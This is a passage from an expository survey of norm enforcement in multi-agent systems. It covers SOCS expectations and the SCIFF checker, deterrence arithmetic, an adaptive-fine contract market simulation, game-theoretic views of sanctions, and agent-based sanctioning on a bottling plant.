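Either answer at any of ten times would have fulfilled the expectation, so there were 20 ways to fulfil it. The violation occurs when the last of them has failed. With a negative expectation, no one has to wait for a deadline. If the auction forbids giving both answers and the auctioneer replies "win" at 9 and "lose" at 12, the violation occurs at 12.

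Without a deadline, an auctioneer could leave a bid unanswered for as long as the auction system kept running. A second auction in the 2003 report also has no deadline. There, an award creates an expectation that the winner will buy the lot. If a selfish winner keeps the €200, that expectation stays pending and is violated only when the society closes its history and assumes that nothing more will happen.

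Small errors in a time limit also matter when a punishment depends on it. Mello and colleagues combine two rules about when an agent should accept a request. Under the first, it should accept more than two but less than ten minutes after receiving the request. Under the second, it should not accept in the first five minutes. They describe the result as a window from minute 6 to minute 10, but the formulas allow minutes 5 to 9, so an agent that relied on the description and accepted at minute 10 would be in violation.

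Mello and colleagues assume that the society can monitor every event that happens in it, so it can treat an event absent from its history as one that did not happen. If the history contains no answer at time 15, the society counts the answer as missing. It would do the same for an answer that was sent through a private channel or lost by the network.

Some expectations concern facts that cannot be checked from a message log. If a seller tells a buyer that a camera works, the rules can make the seller responsible for the truth of the statement, but an impartial party has to find out whether it is true. Mello and colleagues suggest that, without such a party, it is probably best to attach no expectation to the statement and let the buyer decide whom to trust.

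### How the checking program works

The project's checking program, SCIFF, uses *abduction*, which means reasoning with hypotheses that fit what is known so far. A doctor uses abduction to get from symptoms to a possible disease. SCIFF's hypotheses are expectations about what has to happen for the interaction to be correct. As Torroni, Chesani and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations*, describe it, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

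1. SCIFF adds each new event to the history.
2. It applies the rules whose conditions now hold. When a rule offers alternatives, the computation splits into branches, so the €200 bid produces one branch for "win" and another for "lose".
3. In each branch, it compares the expectations with the history and records which are pending, fulfilled or violated.
4. It rules out branches that contradict themselves, for example by expecting an event both to happen and not to happen.
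5. The agents have complied if at least one branch ends with all its expectations fulfilled.

If the auctioneer replies "lose" at time 9, it has complied, because only one of the two branches, "win" or "lose", has to be fulfilled. SCIFF detects a missed deadline as soon as it expires. Alberti and colleagues report a proof that the procedure is sound, meaning that its results agree with the formal definition of compliance.

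The project also built a tool around SCIFF, described in *SOCS-SI* (Alberti, Chesani and colleagues, 2005). A recorder collects events from different sources, a manager puts them into a history, and a verifier passes the history to SCIFF. None of these components needs an agent's code.

A related program, g-SCIFF, checks the rules before any agent uses them. Torroni and colleagues apply it to NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods. The merchant sends the encrypted goods, the customer pays, and the merchant sends the key. The program can prove that the merchant gets the money if and only if the customer gets both the goods and the key. But the proof covers only interactions in which everyone follows the protocol, so it doesn't rule out a merchant taking the money and keeping the key.

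### Planning on an expectation

A norm attached to a role specifies in general terms what the role's holder must do. An expectation applies that norm to a particular transaction and sets a deadline. The bidder in the camera auction knows at time 5 that it should have an answer by 15, so it can plan to look for another camera at 16. Mello and colleagues suggest that the society could publish its expectations to influence its members, and that an agent could use pending expectations to predict what others will do. The reliability of those predictions depends on how often the other agents have complied in the past.

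The role still determines who must do what. In SOCS, a role has a list of capabilities, which include requests its holder may make, and a list of duties. An expectation arises only if the first agent's role entitles it to make the request and the second agent's role includes a duty to respond. The published auction contains an error here, because its rule requires "answer" to be one of the auctioneer's duties, but the role description lists it as a capability. Read literally, the rule never applies, so the auctioneer can ignore every bid without a violation.

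Once the role is corrected, the society can determine exactly when the auctioneer missed its deadline. The expected message names the auctioneer as sender, which identifies the agent whose action is missing, but that agent may not be at fault. In the second auction, two bidders can make equal bids, and the auctioneer then asks a separate agent for a random number to choose the winner. If that agent never replies, the auctioneer cannot properly name a winner. If the auctioneer had a deadline for its answer, it would be in breach because the other agent did not reply.

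Torroni and colleagues acknowledge that expectations have no explicit debtor or creditor and are not tied to responsibility. They contrast expectations with *commitments*, where `C(merchant, customer, receipt)` means that the merchant owes the customer a receipt. An agent can also transfer a commitment, as when a merchant delegates a delivery. To punish the right agent, a society needs information about who is responsible in some form, and in SOCS the designer has to add it.

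### What happens after a violation

An auctioneer that ignores expectations loses nothing when the society records a violation at time 15. Mello and colleagues recognise that a violation should have consequences, but they treat these only in a preliminary extension to the model. They divide the problem into stopping improper events from starting normal business, deciding who is to blame, and returning the society to a state without violations. They address the first two.

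Their example of an improper event is a buyer who accepts an offer that nobody made:

`accept(ferrari_car, 1$)`

Under the normal rules, an acceptance creates an expectation that the seller will deliver, so the seller would have to deliver a Ferrari for a dollar. The designer could require both an offer and an acceptance before delivery, but complicated protocols may reach the same point in many ways, and each would need its own conditions. Mello and colleagues instead add the condition `¬EN(accept)` to the delivery rule, so that an acceptance creates an expectation of delivery only if the acceptance was not itself forbidden.

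Forbidden events can then trigger a separate *recovery protocol*. SCIFF would first try to interpret the history as compliant and use the recovery protocol only if that failed. The designer writes this protocol and specifies in it who the culprit is and what the punishment is. The model therefore allows for sanctions but doesn't help the designer choose one that would influence an indifferent agent. Alberti and colleagues' later paper on deontic operators still lists managing violations as future work.

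The designer has to choose the punishment carefully, because a recovery rule of this kind can only create more expectations. If the new expectation is that the auctioneer pays a fine, the auctioneer can ignore that too, as the buyer of the bicycle could ignore the surcharge. Even when the gatekeeper expels an agent, the 2003 rules create only a negative expectation that the agent will not perform actions reserved for members. If the agent performs them anyway, the society records another violation. Some other program has to block the agent's messages to keep it out.

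Mello and colleagues also sketch a consequence of violations that requires nothing from the violator. Suppose an agent wants to buy an item that two sellers offer at about the same price, and it has dealt with neither. It asks the society's infrastructure, or an agent representing it, which expectations each seller has left unfulfilled. The buyer judges the answer by its own standards, so it may care about late deliveries but not about unanswered questions. It can also adopt a private rule against dealing with anyone who has a certain kind of violation on record.

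A seller that wants future customers would then have a reason to deliver, even if it didn't care about the expectation itself. This works only if the record follows the seller from one sale to the next and buyers consult it. Mello and colleagues also consider keeping violations private. The infrastructure would then publish only its own assessment of each member, and could also publish the criteria it used.

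## How large a sanction must be: a simulated market of contracts

A buyer that avoids sellers with bad records gives every seller a reason to deliver, but the reason may be too weak. A seller that can gain a great deal by cheating once may accept the loss of a few customers. The designer has to work out how much an agent must stand to lose, which depends on how much it gains by cheating and how likely the society is to catch it.

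### The deterrence condition

Take a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average gain or loss. It gains $g$ by violating a norm. The society catches it with probability $p$, and it then loses $s$. Assuming that it complies when the two options are equally good, it complies when

$$p \cdot s \ge g$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The gain is 40 and the chance of being caught is one in four.

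| What the agent loses if caught | Smallest sufficient fine |
| --- | --- |
| The fine | 160 |
| The fine and a membership worth 100 | 60 |
| The fine and a membership that it can replace for 10 | 150 |

In the first row, the agent escapes three times out of four, so the fine has to be four times the gain. In the second, expulsion provides 100 of the required sanction of 160. In the third, the agent returns under a new name. *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006) points out that an open system cannot easily control who joins. If a new name costs 10 and restores all the benefits of membership, expulsion costs the agent only 10.

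If new names are cheap, an agent can also avoid the fine by abandoning the name that the society bills. It then loses only 10, or 2.5 on average, however large the fine is. The society therefore needs to hold something that the agent cannot take with it, such as a deposit. It could also charge for entry, but honest newcomers would have to pay too.

Incomplete expulsion still has some value. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues simulated a society whose members enforce norms by ostracising violators. Complete ostracism was not always possible, but the number of victims fell substantially.

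In the formula, doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $s$. People seem to respond more to $p$. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) concludes from the research on punishment that its perceived certainty matters most. A program that calculates $p \cdot s$ would respond equally to both, although it too can only act on its own estimate of $p$.

### Contracts as trees of obligations

The designer of an open market does not know what each agent would gain by cheating. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Porto, *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, Lopes Cardoso (2010) tried to set fines without that knowledge. In his simulated market, fines start at zero and rise wherever agents often break their contracts. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira had published the model and its first results a year earlier in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a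 Normative Framework*.

The simulation assumes that the market detects every violation, at no cost. It also assumes that agents cannot escape a fine, for instance because they paid a deposit on entry. With $p = 1$, the deterrence condition reduces to $s \ge g$.

Each contract is a *commitment tree*. A node is an obligation of one party to the other, and two branches lead from it to whatever obligation follows if the party fulfils or violates it. One of the trees has four obligations, which would fit a camera sale like this:

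1. The buyer must pay.
2. If the buyer pays, the seller must deliver.
3. If the seller does not deliver, it must give a refund.
4. If the buyer does not pay, it must compensate the seller.

An agent loses 10 by fulfilling any obligation, and the other party gains 12. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each ends up 2 ahead. Every obligation also has its own fine, on top of any remedy in the contract.

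### Who signs and who complies

Two numbers, each from 0 up to but not including 1, describe an agent. Its *risk tolerance* $R$ determines whether it signs. It accepts a role in a contract only if the highest fine attached to that role satisfies

$$\text{highest fine} \le 10 \cdot \frac{R}{1-R}$$

Its *social awareness* $S$ determines whether it complies after signing. It fulfils an obligation if

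$$\text{outcome of violating} - \text{outcome of fulfilling} \le 10 \cdot \frac{S}{1-S}$$

An agent with $S = 0$ violates whenever that pays. As $S$ rises, the agent gives up larger gains in order to comply. Since the right-hand sides have the same form, one table covers both:

| Value of $R$ or $S$ | Highest fine it accepts, or largest gain it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
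| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 40 |

If a seller thinks only about its next move, delivering costs it 10 and not delivering costs it the fine. With no fine, sellers whose social awareness is below 0.5 do not deliver, which is half of them if the values are evenly spread. A fine of 5 reduces this share to a third, a fine of 8 reduces it to a sixth, and a fine of 10 makes every seller deliver.

Lopes Cardoso also gave agents more elaborate ways to estimate outcomes, eight in all. In some, an agent counts what the other party will owe it in return, assuming that party will comply. In the most demanding, a *minimax* strategy, the agent searches the whole tree and assumes that the other party will do whatever is best for itself.

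### How the market adjusts its fines

After each step of the simulation, the market counts how many agents violated each obligation and compares the count with a tolerated number:

$$\text{tolerated} = \frac{2TN}{1+e^{-5x/N}} - TN$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents in the market, $x$ is the number that had to decide about this obligation, and $T$ is a threshold set at 0.1. If there are more violations than this, the fine rises by 0.1. Otherwise it falls by 0.01, unless it is already zero.

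For obligations that few agents reach, the formula allows a larger share of violations than the 10% the threshold suggests. In a market of 10,000 agents, it allows about 987 violations (about a tenth) if everybody has to decide and 25 (a quarter) if only 100 do.

The resulting fines keep violations near the tolerated number, though Lopes Cardoso describes them as the lowest fines that keep violations below it. A fine rises ten times as fast as it falls, so it can stay near one level only if violations exceed the tolerated number in about one step out of eleven.

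### What happened in the runs

Each run had 10,000 agents and 1,000 steps. Fines began at zero, and risk tolerance and social awareness were evenly spread across the population. The simulation acted as each agent's contract partner and always complied.

The simplest contract had two obligations, to pay and to deliver. Agents counted what their partner would owe them in return, so buyers paid 10 to receive 12. Sellers had nothing further to gain by delivering, and the market raised the fine for non-delivery until violations declined. The thesis and the paper show the fine only as a curve, but the formulas imply that it settled between about 6.7 and 8.9.

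The same reasoning applies to the four-obligation contract, where the market also had to fine sellers that failed to give a refund. Only sellers that have already failed to deliver reach that obligation. These are the less socially aware sellers, so the fine must be higher. For example, a fine of 7.5 for failing to deliver leaves a fifth of sellers in violation, and getting three quarters of them to give refunds would take a fine of about 9.5.

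Minimax agents behaved differently in this contract. At first, buyers did not pay because they expected the seller to keep the money and refuse a refund. The market imposed fines in response, and once the fines for withholding refunds and compensation were high enough, fines for failing to pay or deliver were no longer needed. Violations of the obligations to pay and deliver stopped before step 400.

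Unlike the surcharge in the bicycle sale, the last fine here is unavoidable, so reasoning backwards from it shows that the earlier steps are safe. The fine on refunds also affects the buyer, who never has to pay it, because the buyer now predicts that the seller will do its part and is willing to pay first.

The buyers were wrong to distrust their partners at first, since the partners always complied. The buyers could not learn this, because their strategy uses the contract and the fines to predict what a partner will do and does not take into account what earlier partners did.

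Lopes Cardoso included a seven-obligation contract that was unfair to the party that moved first. If everybody complied, that party paid 10, received 12 and paid another 10, for a loss of 8. It could instead skip its first obligation, perform the remedy for 10 and receive 12. Agents that compared the two chose the second, so the market raised the fine on the first obligation. Agents then came out ahead by complying at first and skipping the last payment, and the market raised the fine there too.

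The market therefore corrected for a badly written contract without anyone identifying the mistake. It is less clear whether the market should have done so, because the fines discouraged the first party from leaving a deal that was still bad.

### Fines that keep agents out

A high fine prevents violations among the agents that sign, but it also makes fewer agents willing to sign. When risk tolerance is evenly spread, the signing rule implies that a third of the agents offered a role will refuse it if the fine is 5, half if it is 10, and four fifths if it is 40.

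In the runs, the number of contracts fell noticeably only with minimax agents. Lopes Cardoso explains that these agents use more information, so the market needs higher fines to control them. Role assignment probably contributes too. The simulation offers an agent a random role each time, so an agent that refuses to be a fined seller may soon become an unfined buyer. With minimax agents in the four-obligation contract, both roles end up with a substantial fine, so a cautious agent has no safe role to wait for.

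He then varied the population, using that contract and minimax agents. In one set of runs, most agents had a risk tolerance close to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. The highest fines were lower in more cautious populations. Higher fines on paying and delivering, which had been unnecessary before, partly compensated for this. In another set, fines were lower when social awareness clustered around 0.5 than around 0.1.

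Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira conclude in *Risk Tolerance and Social Awareness* that risk-averse or socially concerned populations cause lower fines. Socially concerned agents need less of a threat to comply. Risk-averse agents stay out of the market when fines are high, and if nobody enters, there are no violations to count. The adjustment rule lowers the fine in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from a low fine alone whether agents are complying or staying out of the market.

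The mechanism failed when both characteristics clustered around 0.1. Few agents signed, and those that did broke their contracts. Under the formulas, an agent with both values at 0.1 signs only if no single fine exceeds 1.1, but it performs an obligation that costs 10 only if it faces fines totalling at least 8.9. Because signing depends only on the highest fine, the market can raise the total by fining two successive violations, but only to 2.2.

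Fines are set for each obligation, not for each agent, so when one seller cheats, the fine rises for every seller. Honest but cautious sellers may leave because others cheated.

The simulation doesn't show how far this would happen in practice, because the agents' reluctance to sign comes directly from the signing rule Lopes Cardoso gave them. He justifies the rule by arguing that agents may violate a norm unintentionally, so a fine is risky even for those that mean to comply. That is plausible for real deliveries, but his simulated agents never make mistakes, so one that intends to comply has no reason to fear a fine of any size.

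Assuming perfect detection also understates the trade-off. If the market caught only one violation in four, it would take a fine of 40 to deter a purely selfish seller that saves 10 by not delivering. Under the signing rule, a fine of 40 would put off 80% of the agents offered the role, compared with 50% for a fine of 10.

### Norms as a game against the system

Lopes Cardoso's agents know that the market will detect and fine every violation. Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, drop that certainty. They describe the normative system as if it were another agent, with beliefs, desires and goals of its own, so that an agent deciding whether to comply is playing a game against it. Roughly, an agent has an obligation to do $x$, backed by a sanction, when four things are true:

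- The system has $x$ as a goal.
- If the agent does not do $x$, the system has the goal of counting that as a violation.
- If the system counts it as a violation, it has the goal of applying the sanction.
- The agent wants to avoid the sanction.

The second and third conditions describe separate decisions, and the agent tries to predict both before it acts. Suppose a seller ships a camera with a scratched lens. The buyer may not notice the scratch. If the buyer complains, the marketplace may decide that scratches are normal on a used camera. Even if it records a violation, it may let a good customer off. The $p$ in the deterrence condition is the chance that none of these things happens. If the buyer notices half the time, the marketplace upholds 80% of complaints and it punishes 62.5% of the violations it records, then $p$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.625$, or 0.25. (These numbers are illustrative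 too.)

So the marketplace could make its sanctions more effective without raising the fine or watching more closely. If it punished every violation it recorded, $p$ would rise to 0.4, and the fine needed to offset a gain of 40 would drop from 160 to 100.

*Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) had already separated the choice of laws from the choice of a control system to enforce them, and considered monitoring that does not observe everything. A designer may have a good law against shipping damaged cameras but no affordable way to enforce it.

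Under the fourth condition, a fine creates no such obligation for an agent that does not mind paying it. The game matters mainly for selfish agents, although Lopes Cardoso reports that Boella and van der Torre also allow for agents that comply regardless of sanctions.

### When the numbers are wrong

The deterrence condition requires a value for $g$, and agents have no reason to reveal theirs. A fine of 160 deters an agent that would gain 40, but an agent that would gain 400 requires a fine of 1,600. The adaptive market does not need $g$ because it responds to violations. However, it counts them regardless of how serious they are, so a few enormous frauds can stay below the tolerated number indefinitely.

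It also needs time, because a fine takes at least 80 steps to climb from zero to 8, and agents can profit from cheating in the meantime. Lopes Cardoso did not test a population that changes during a run, but expects the market to adapt quickly because it keeps lowering its fines. That seems too optimistic, since a fine would take 800 steps, most of a full run, to fall from 8 back to zero, and cautious newcomers might stay away throughout.

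Some violations have nothing to do with $g$. *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and Van der Torre, 2004) classifies the reasons for violating an obligation by how complex an agent is, starting with its motivations and then adding its abilities, beliefs and power to observe its surroundings. If a seller cannot deliver because its courier is on strike, a higher fine may only persuade it not to sign a contract next time.

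A fine also cannot take more than the agent has to lose. If an agent has only 100 on deposit, a fine of 160 takes only 100, and at $p = 0.25$ the expected loss is 25, less than the gain of 40. The society could improve detection until $p$ reaches 0.4, or require a deposit of 160. But Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira acknowledge that some agents cannot meet higher financial requirements, so a larger deposit would also exclude honest agents that are poor.

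Finally, agents can influence $p$. One that can observe its surroundings might wait until nobody is monitoring, and another might pay to disguise what it does. Suppose that spending 10 halves the chance of being caught, from 0.25 to 0.125, while the gain is still 40 and the fine 160:

| Choice | Gain | Cost of disguise | Average fine | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
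| Violate openly | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Violate in disguise | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The fine of 160 no longer deters this agent, and the society would need one of 240. Larger fines also make disguise more attractive. With a fine below 80, this agent would save money by violating openly rather than in disguise. The society could instead keep the fine at 160 and make disguise more expensive. If disguise cost 20, the agent would gain nothing by violating in disguise.

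## Who applies the sanction: agents on a production line

Lopes Cardoso's simulated market detected every violation and collected every fine at no cost, so no agent had to decide whether to punish. In other systems, agents make that decision. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that a central authority becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems, and that agents should supervise one another. They designed a programming language and an agent architecture for this and applied them to a plant that bottles milk and yogurt.

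### Norms and sanctions as separate objects

The language, NPL(s), extends the Normative Programming Language (NPL) of Hübner, Boissier and Bordini. In NPL, a designer could express a sanction only through other constructs, for example as somebody's obligation to collect a fine. NPL(s) has separate rules for sanctions. This program adapts an example from Yan and colleagues to a camera sale:

```
norm n1: paid(camera)
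  -> obligation(alice, true, shipped(camera), '3 days')
  if unfulfilled: sr1(alice, 20).

norm n2: sanction(A, fine(X))
  -> obligation(bob, true, collect(A, X), '2 days')
  if unfulfilled: sr2.

sanction-rule sr1(A, X): not emergency(A) -> sanction(A, fine(X)).
sanction-rule sr2 -> sanction(bob, removal).
```

An obligation specifies the agent that bears it, a condition that keeps it in force, the result to achieve and the deadline. For example, Alice has three days to ship the camera once the buyer has paid. If she misses the deadline, rule `sr1` fines her €20 unless she has an emergency. Norm `n2` then gives Bob two days to collect the fine, and `sr2` calls for his removal if he does not.

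The exception for emergencies belongs to the sanction rule. If Alice's warehouse floods, she still violates the norm but owes no fine. Several norms can share one sanction rule. Fulfilling a norm can also trigger a sanction rule, for example one that pays a bonus.

The NPL(s) interpreter only derives facts such as `sanction(alice, fine(20))`, so something else has to carry out the sanction. The environment could do this, as with automatic fines for drivers who run red lights, but Yan and colleagues concentrate on agents.

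### One underfilled bottle

The plant, myJoghurt, is a laboratory installation. A *plant agent* distributes orders among the filling stations, and a *unit agent* runs each station. A *valve agent* estimates how fast the liquid will flow and decides how long to open the valve. The estimate can be wrong because liquids differ and residues gradually clog the valve.

Agents that enforce norms have two stores of information. *De Jure* contains the norms and sanction rules, and *De Facto* contains the history of past sanctions and their effects. The architecture also defines five capabilities, which a developer can distribute among the agents:

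- The Detector notices when an agent complies with a norm or violates it.
- The Evaluator decides which sanctions to apply, if any.
- The Executor applies them.
- The Controller assesses whether they worked.
- The Legislator revises the norms and sanction rules.

The case study leaves out the Controller and the Legislator. Suppose a customer orders 500 ml of milk, with a tolerance of 10 ml either way, and the station delivers 470 ml. (The volumes are illustrative.) The plant responds as follows:

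1. **Obligation.** The plant agent sends the order, and a norm gives the unit agent an obligation to fill the bottle to between 490 and 510 ml.
2. **Detection.** The unit agent perceives the level in the finished bottle, and its NPL(s) engine detects the violation.
3. **Evaluation.** The unit agent records that the bottle was 30 ml short. It also updates its *image* of the valve agent, which is its opinion based on direct experience, and the number of violations in a row.
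4. **Choice.** If the image has fallen below a threshold, the unit agent chooses between two sanctions. After one or two violations in a row, it tells the valve agent to adjust its estimate of the flow. From the third, it tells the valve agent to start the valve's self-cleaning procedure.
5. **Execution.** The new sanction fact triggers a plan in the unit agent, which sends the valve agent a signal. The valve agent then changes its estimate or starts the cleaning.

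The plant agent can also sanction the unit agent, so the full list has two levels:

| Who applies it | To whom | Sanction | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Adjust the flow estimate | Image below a threshold |
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Start self-cleaning | Three violations in a row |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Adjust the unit agent's image | Image below a threshold |
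| Plant agent | Unit agent | Stop considering it for orders | Five violations in a row |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Require manual repair of the station | Five violations in a row |

The list and the description of the program give different conditions for self-cleaning. The list requires only three violations in a row, while the description also requires the valve agent's image to be below the threshold. Under the description, a valve that clogs after a long good record might have to spoil more bottles before it is cleaned. The last two sanctions also fit together badly. Yan and colleagues describe the exclusion from orders as permanent, so a station could come back from repair and still get no work.

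Several of these sanctions depend on counting repeated violations. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) add operators for violations to `CTL*`, a logic of branching time, so that a designer can track repeated violations and link norms to one another.

The case study is a demonstration in which Yan and colleagues implemented the system and showed how its parts fit together. The sanctions are meant to make bottle filling more accurate, but the case study does not show that they do. Yan and colleagues report no figures for filling accuracy and no comparison with a plant without sanctions, and they leave a trial in the real plant to future work.

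The demonstration also provides little evidence about indifferent agents. Yan and colleagues assume that Executors are obedient, and the valve agent is an Executor because it carries out the correction the unit agent orders. This assumption is reasonable for a valve agent that wants to fill bottles correctly and has misjudged the milk, but one that did not care could ignore the signal. Excluding a unit agent from orders is more reliable because the plant agent only has to stop sending them, although this deters the unit agent only if it wants orders.

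### Kinds of sanction

The architecture follows the sanctioning model in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, by Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues. They define a sanction as a reaction to a violation or to compliance, so a reward is also a sanction. Their typology of sanctions has six dimensions. *Gavel*, by de Lima, Nardin and Sichman, builds these dimensions into a software framework for enforcement.

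Nardin and colleagues illustrate the variety of sanctions with three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, who have solar panels and sell spare electricity through a broker. The broker pays $0.05 per kWh for at least 1,000 kWh a month and $0.02 for smaller amounts. At Joseph's suggestion, the neighbours agree to supply at least 350 kWh each, which would earn them $17.50 each. But Mary has neglected the recommended servicing, and her panel breaks down. If she supplies nothing, John and Joseph sell 700 kWh at the lower price and earn $7 each.

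Reactions from this and related situations can illustrate each dimension:

| Dimension | Some of its values | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Guidance, incapacitation | The neighbours advise Mary to have her panel serviced. A regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days. |
| Issuer | Formal, informal | A regulator fines an energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit. The neighbours complain about Mary. |
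| Locus | Self-directed, other-directed | Mary blames herself. John blames Mary. |
| Mode | Direct, indirect | John and Joseph ask Mary for compensation. They tell others that she is unreliable. |
| Polarity | Positive, negative | The others thank Joseph for his idea. They criticise Mary. |
| Discernability | Noticeable, unnoticeable | Mary receives a demand for compensation. John quietly trusts her less. |

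Some of these sanctions can't be expected to influence an agent that doesn't care about the norm. Self-blame requires a conscience, or at least a program that imitates one. An unnoticeable sanction can protect John from a second loss, but it gives Mary no reason to service her panel unless she guesses that the sanction is coming.

The effect of a reputational sanction depends on how widely the information spreads. John's image of Mary comes from his own dealings with her, whereas her *reputation* is an opinion that other people share. If only John thinks badly of her, she loses one partner, but with a bad reputation she may lose partners she has never met. Neighbours can likewise reward Joseph for a good idea without paying him, by telling others about it.

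The enforcer may also have fewer options than the typology suggests. When the energy provider fails to supply power, the broker would like to switch to another, but no other provider in the region is large enough, so the broker has to rely on the reactions its contract allows, such as suing. The same would be true of a plant agent with only one filling station.

### Repairing a breach and having authority to punish

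Yan and colleagues specify what an enforcer should do but say little about where its authority comes from. Fornara and Colombetti's *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (2008) treats that authority as a separate part of a norm. Each norm identifies its debtor and creditor by role. When an event activates the norm, the system creates a commitment for every agent in the debtor's role.

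The norm also contains the two kinds of sanction from the bicycle sale, the violator's a-sanction and the enforcer's p-sanction. Fornara and Colombetti show how they combine in a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Suppose an auctioneer asks €300 for a camera. If nobody accepts within 30 seconds, it has five seconds to lower the price to €290. It stays silent, which has two consequences:

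- The auctioneer must pay a fine within a set time. If it does, it extinguishes the violation.
- The system running the auction gets the authority to announce €290 itself and to lower the auctioneer's public reputation.

Authority here means the power to make an act take effect. A bidder without it could send everyone a message saying "€290", but the price would still be €300. The system gives the enforcer this power when the violation occurs and withdraws it after one use, so the enforcer cannot punish the same breach again. Announcing the lower price also repairs some of the damage, since the auction can continue without the auctioneer's help.

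An enforcer can have the authority to punish without being obliged to. If it does nothing, Fornara and Colombetti leave the violator's commitment unchanged, because they think a violator should not have to answer for an enforcer's inaction. A designer who wants to be sure of a reaction can add a norm that requires the enforcer to act. That starts the regress Grossi and colleagues described, and Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where to end it, which leaves some violations unpunished.

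An agent can also fail because it has a duty without the authority to carry it out. Bob has to collect €20 from Alice, but if the marketplace never gives him access to her account, he can only ask her to pay, and he will be removed if she doesn't.

### Why an enforcer might do nothing

In Gavel, an Executor can decline to carry out a decision to punish, either because it lacks the resources or because punishing is against its interests. De Lima and colleagues tested their framework in a public goods game, which shows why an enforcer might abstain. Agents in a group decide whether to contribute tokens to a pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the group, including those who contributed nothing.

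In an illustrative group of five, each agent can contribute 10 tokens to a pool that is doubled and shared equally. If everybody contributes, each agent gets 20 back and gains 10. If one agent free-rides, everyone gets 16, so the free-rider gains 16 and the others gain 6. Free-riding earns it 6 extra tokens and costs each of the others 4.

Now suppose one contributor can spend 2 tokens to punish the free-rider and so make it contribute in future. If the group stays together, the punisher recovers its 2 tokens in the next round. But the other three contributors also gain 4 each and spend nothing, so each would prefer to let somebody else punish.

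De Lima and colleagues form new groups at random in every round, which makes punishing even less attractive. In a population of 100, a punisher has about a 4% chance of meeting the same free-rider in the next round. It can expect to gain about 0.16 tokens per round and would need 13 rounds to recover the tokens it spent. Nearly all the benefit goes to agents that spent nothing on the punishment.

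An agent can contribute honestly to the pool and still free-ride by leaving enforcement to others. Social Capital Research's web article *social sanctions* calls sanctioning a "second-order social dilemma" and links it to Robert Axelrod's 1986 work on metanorms, which are norms about punishing those who break other norms. De Lima and colleagues include such free-riders in their game as "cooperators", who always contribute and never punish. Their "nice" agents also always contribute, but may pay to punish.

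The game's free-riders never change their strategy, so punishment cannot deter them. It can only take their tokens until their balance drops below zero and the game removes them. Gossip is an alternative to punishment, but the game limits how much each agent can spread in a round and assumes nobody lies.

The bottling plant partly avoids the second-order problem because the unit agent loses orders if its valve agent keeps getting the bottles wrong. Even a selfish unit agent that wants orders therefore has a reason to correct the valve agent. Designers can't always find an enforcer that is harmed by the mistakes it has to correct.

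### Giving the enforcer a duty

One response to the problem is norm `n2`, which requires Bob to collect Alice's fine or lose his place. This works if his place is worth more to him than the effort of collecting and more than any bribe. Alice would pay Bob up to €20 not to collect. If he takes €15 and accepts removal, she saves €5, because `n2` names only Bob and nobody else has a duty to collect. A norm addressed to Bob's role would let his replacement take over the duty.

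Someone then has to remove Bob. In the original example, Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can do this, so the chain passes through two agents and ends in software.

That last step is easier than the first. The software only has to check whether Bob collected the fine within two days, not whether Alice shipped the camera. If Bob expects to be caught, the software will rarely have to remove him. But this check would not reveal whether Alice was innocent. It also covers only violations on record, so if Bob were the Detector as well, he could avoid collecting fines by never reporting violations.

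### Paying the enforcer

Rewards can make enforcement worthwhile without threatening anyone. In NPL(s), a designer could add a rule to `n2` that rewards Bob when he fulfils his duty. Nardin and colleagues discuss a similar solution for reputation systems, where rational agents have no built-in incentive to report honestly on others. They cite a 2010 analysis by Heitz and colleagues, which found that rewarding agents who share information would improve reporting.

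The reward has to depend on whether the fine is deserved. If Bob gets a tenth of every fine, he earns €2 by fining Alice for a camera she never shipped and another €2 by fining an honest seller. A flat fee per report would also encourage false reports. The society could give less weight to reports from agents with a poor record, a remedy Nardin and colleagues list, but somebody would then have to judge the reporters.

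Bob also has to trust whoever pays him. A marketplace could promise him €2 and keep it, and he would then need a way to enforce the promise. So payment solves the problem of Bob's effort, but the society still depends on an honest judge and a reliable paymaster. The marketplace can deal with the paymaster by having software deduct Bob's share from the fine automatically, but the same software might be able to collect the whole fine without Bob.

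### Leaving it to the platform

Under Fornara and Colombetti's proposal, the society's own software, not Bob, would apply sanctions. They argue that agents' owners can reasonably take part in an open system only if they know that certain violations will be punished unless the software fails. Software also has no tokens to save and cannot be bribed.

*A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012) presents a design for this kind of enforcement in Magentix, a platform for open agent systems. Each norm applies to a role and includes a sanction and a reward. One component, the Norm Manager, tracks which norms are active. Another, the Norm Enforcer, tracks who holds which role, watches for the relevant events and applies the sanction or reward. It also publishes the result, so other agents can avoid a violator.

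The rewards can reach agents that a fine cannot. If an agent breaks no prohibition while it is in force, the Norm Enforcer rewards it when the prohibition expires. An agent with nothing on deposit can still lose that reward. Undetected violators get it as well, however, so with a reward $r$ the deterrence condition $p \cdot s \ge g$ becomes

$$p \cdot (s + r) \ge g$$

A reward of 60 therefore deters as much as raising the fine by 60 would, if the agent could pay the larger fine. But the platform has to pay the reward to every agent it does not catch.

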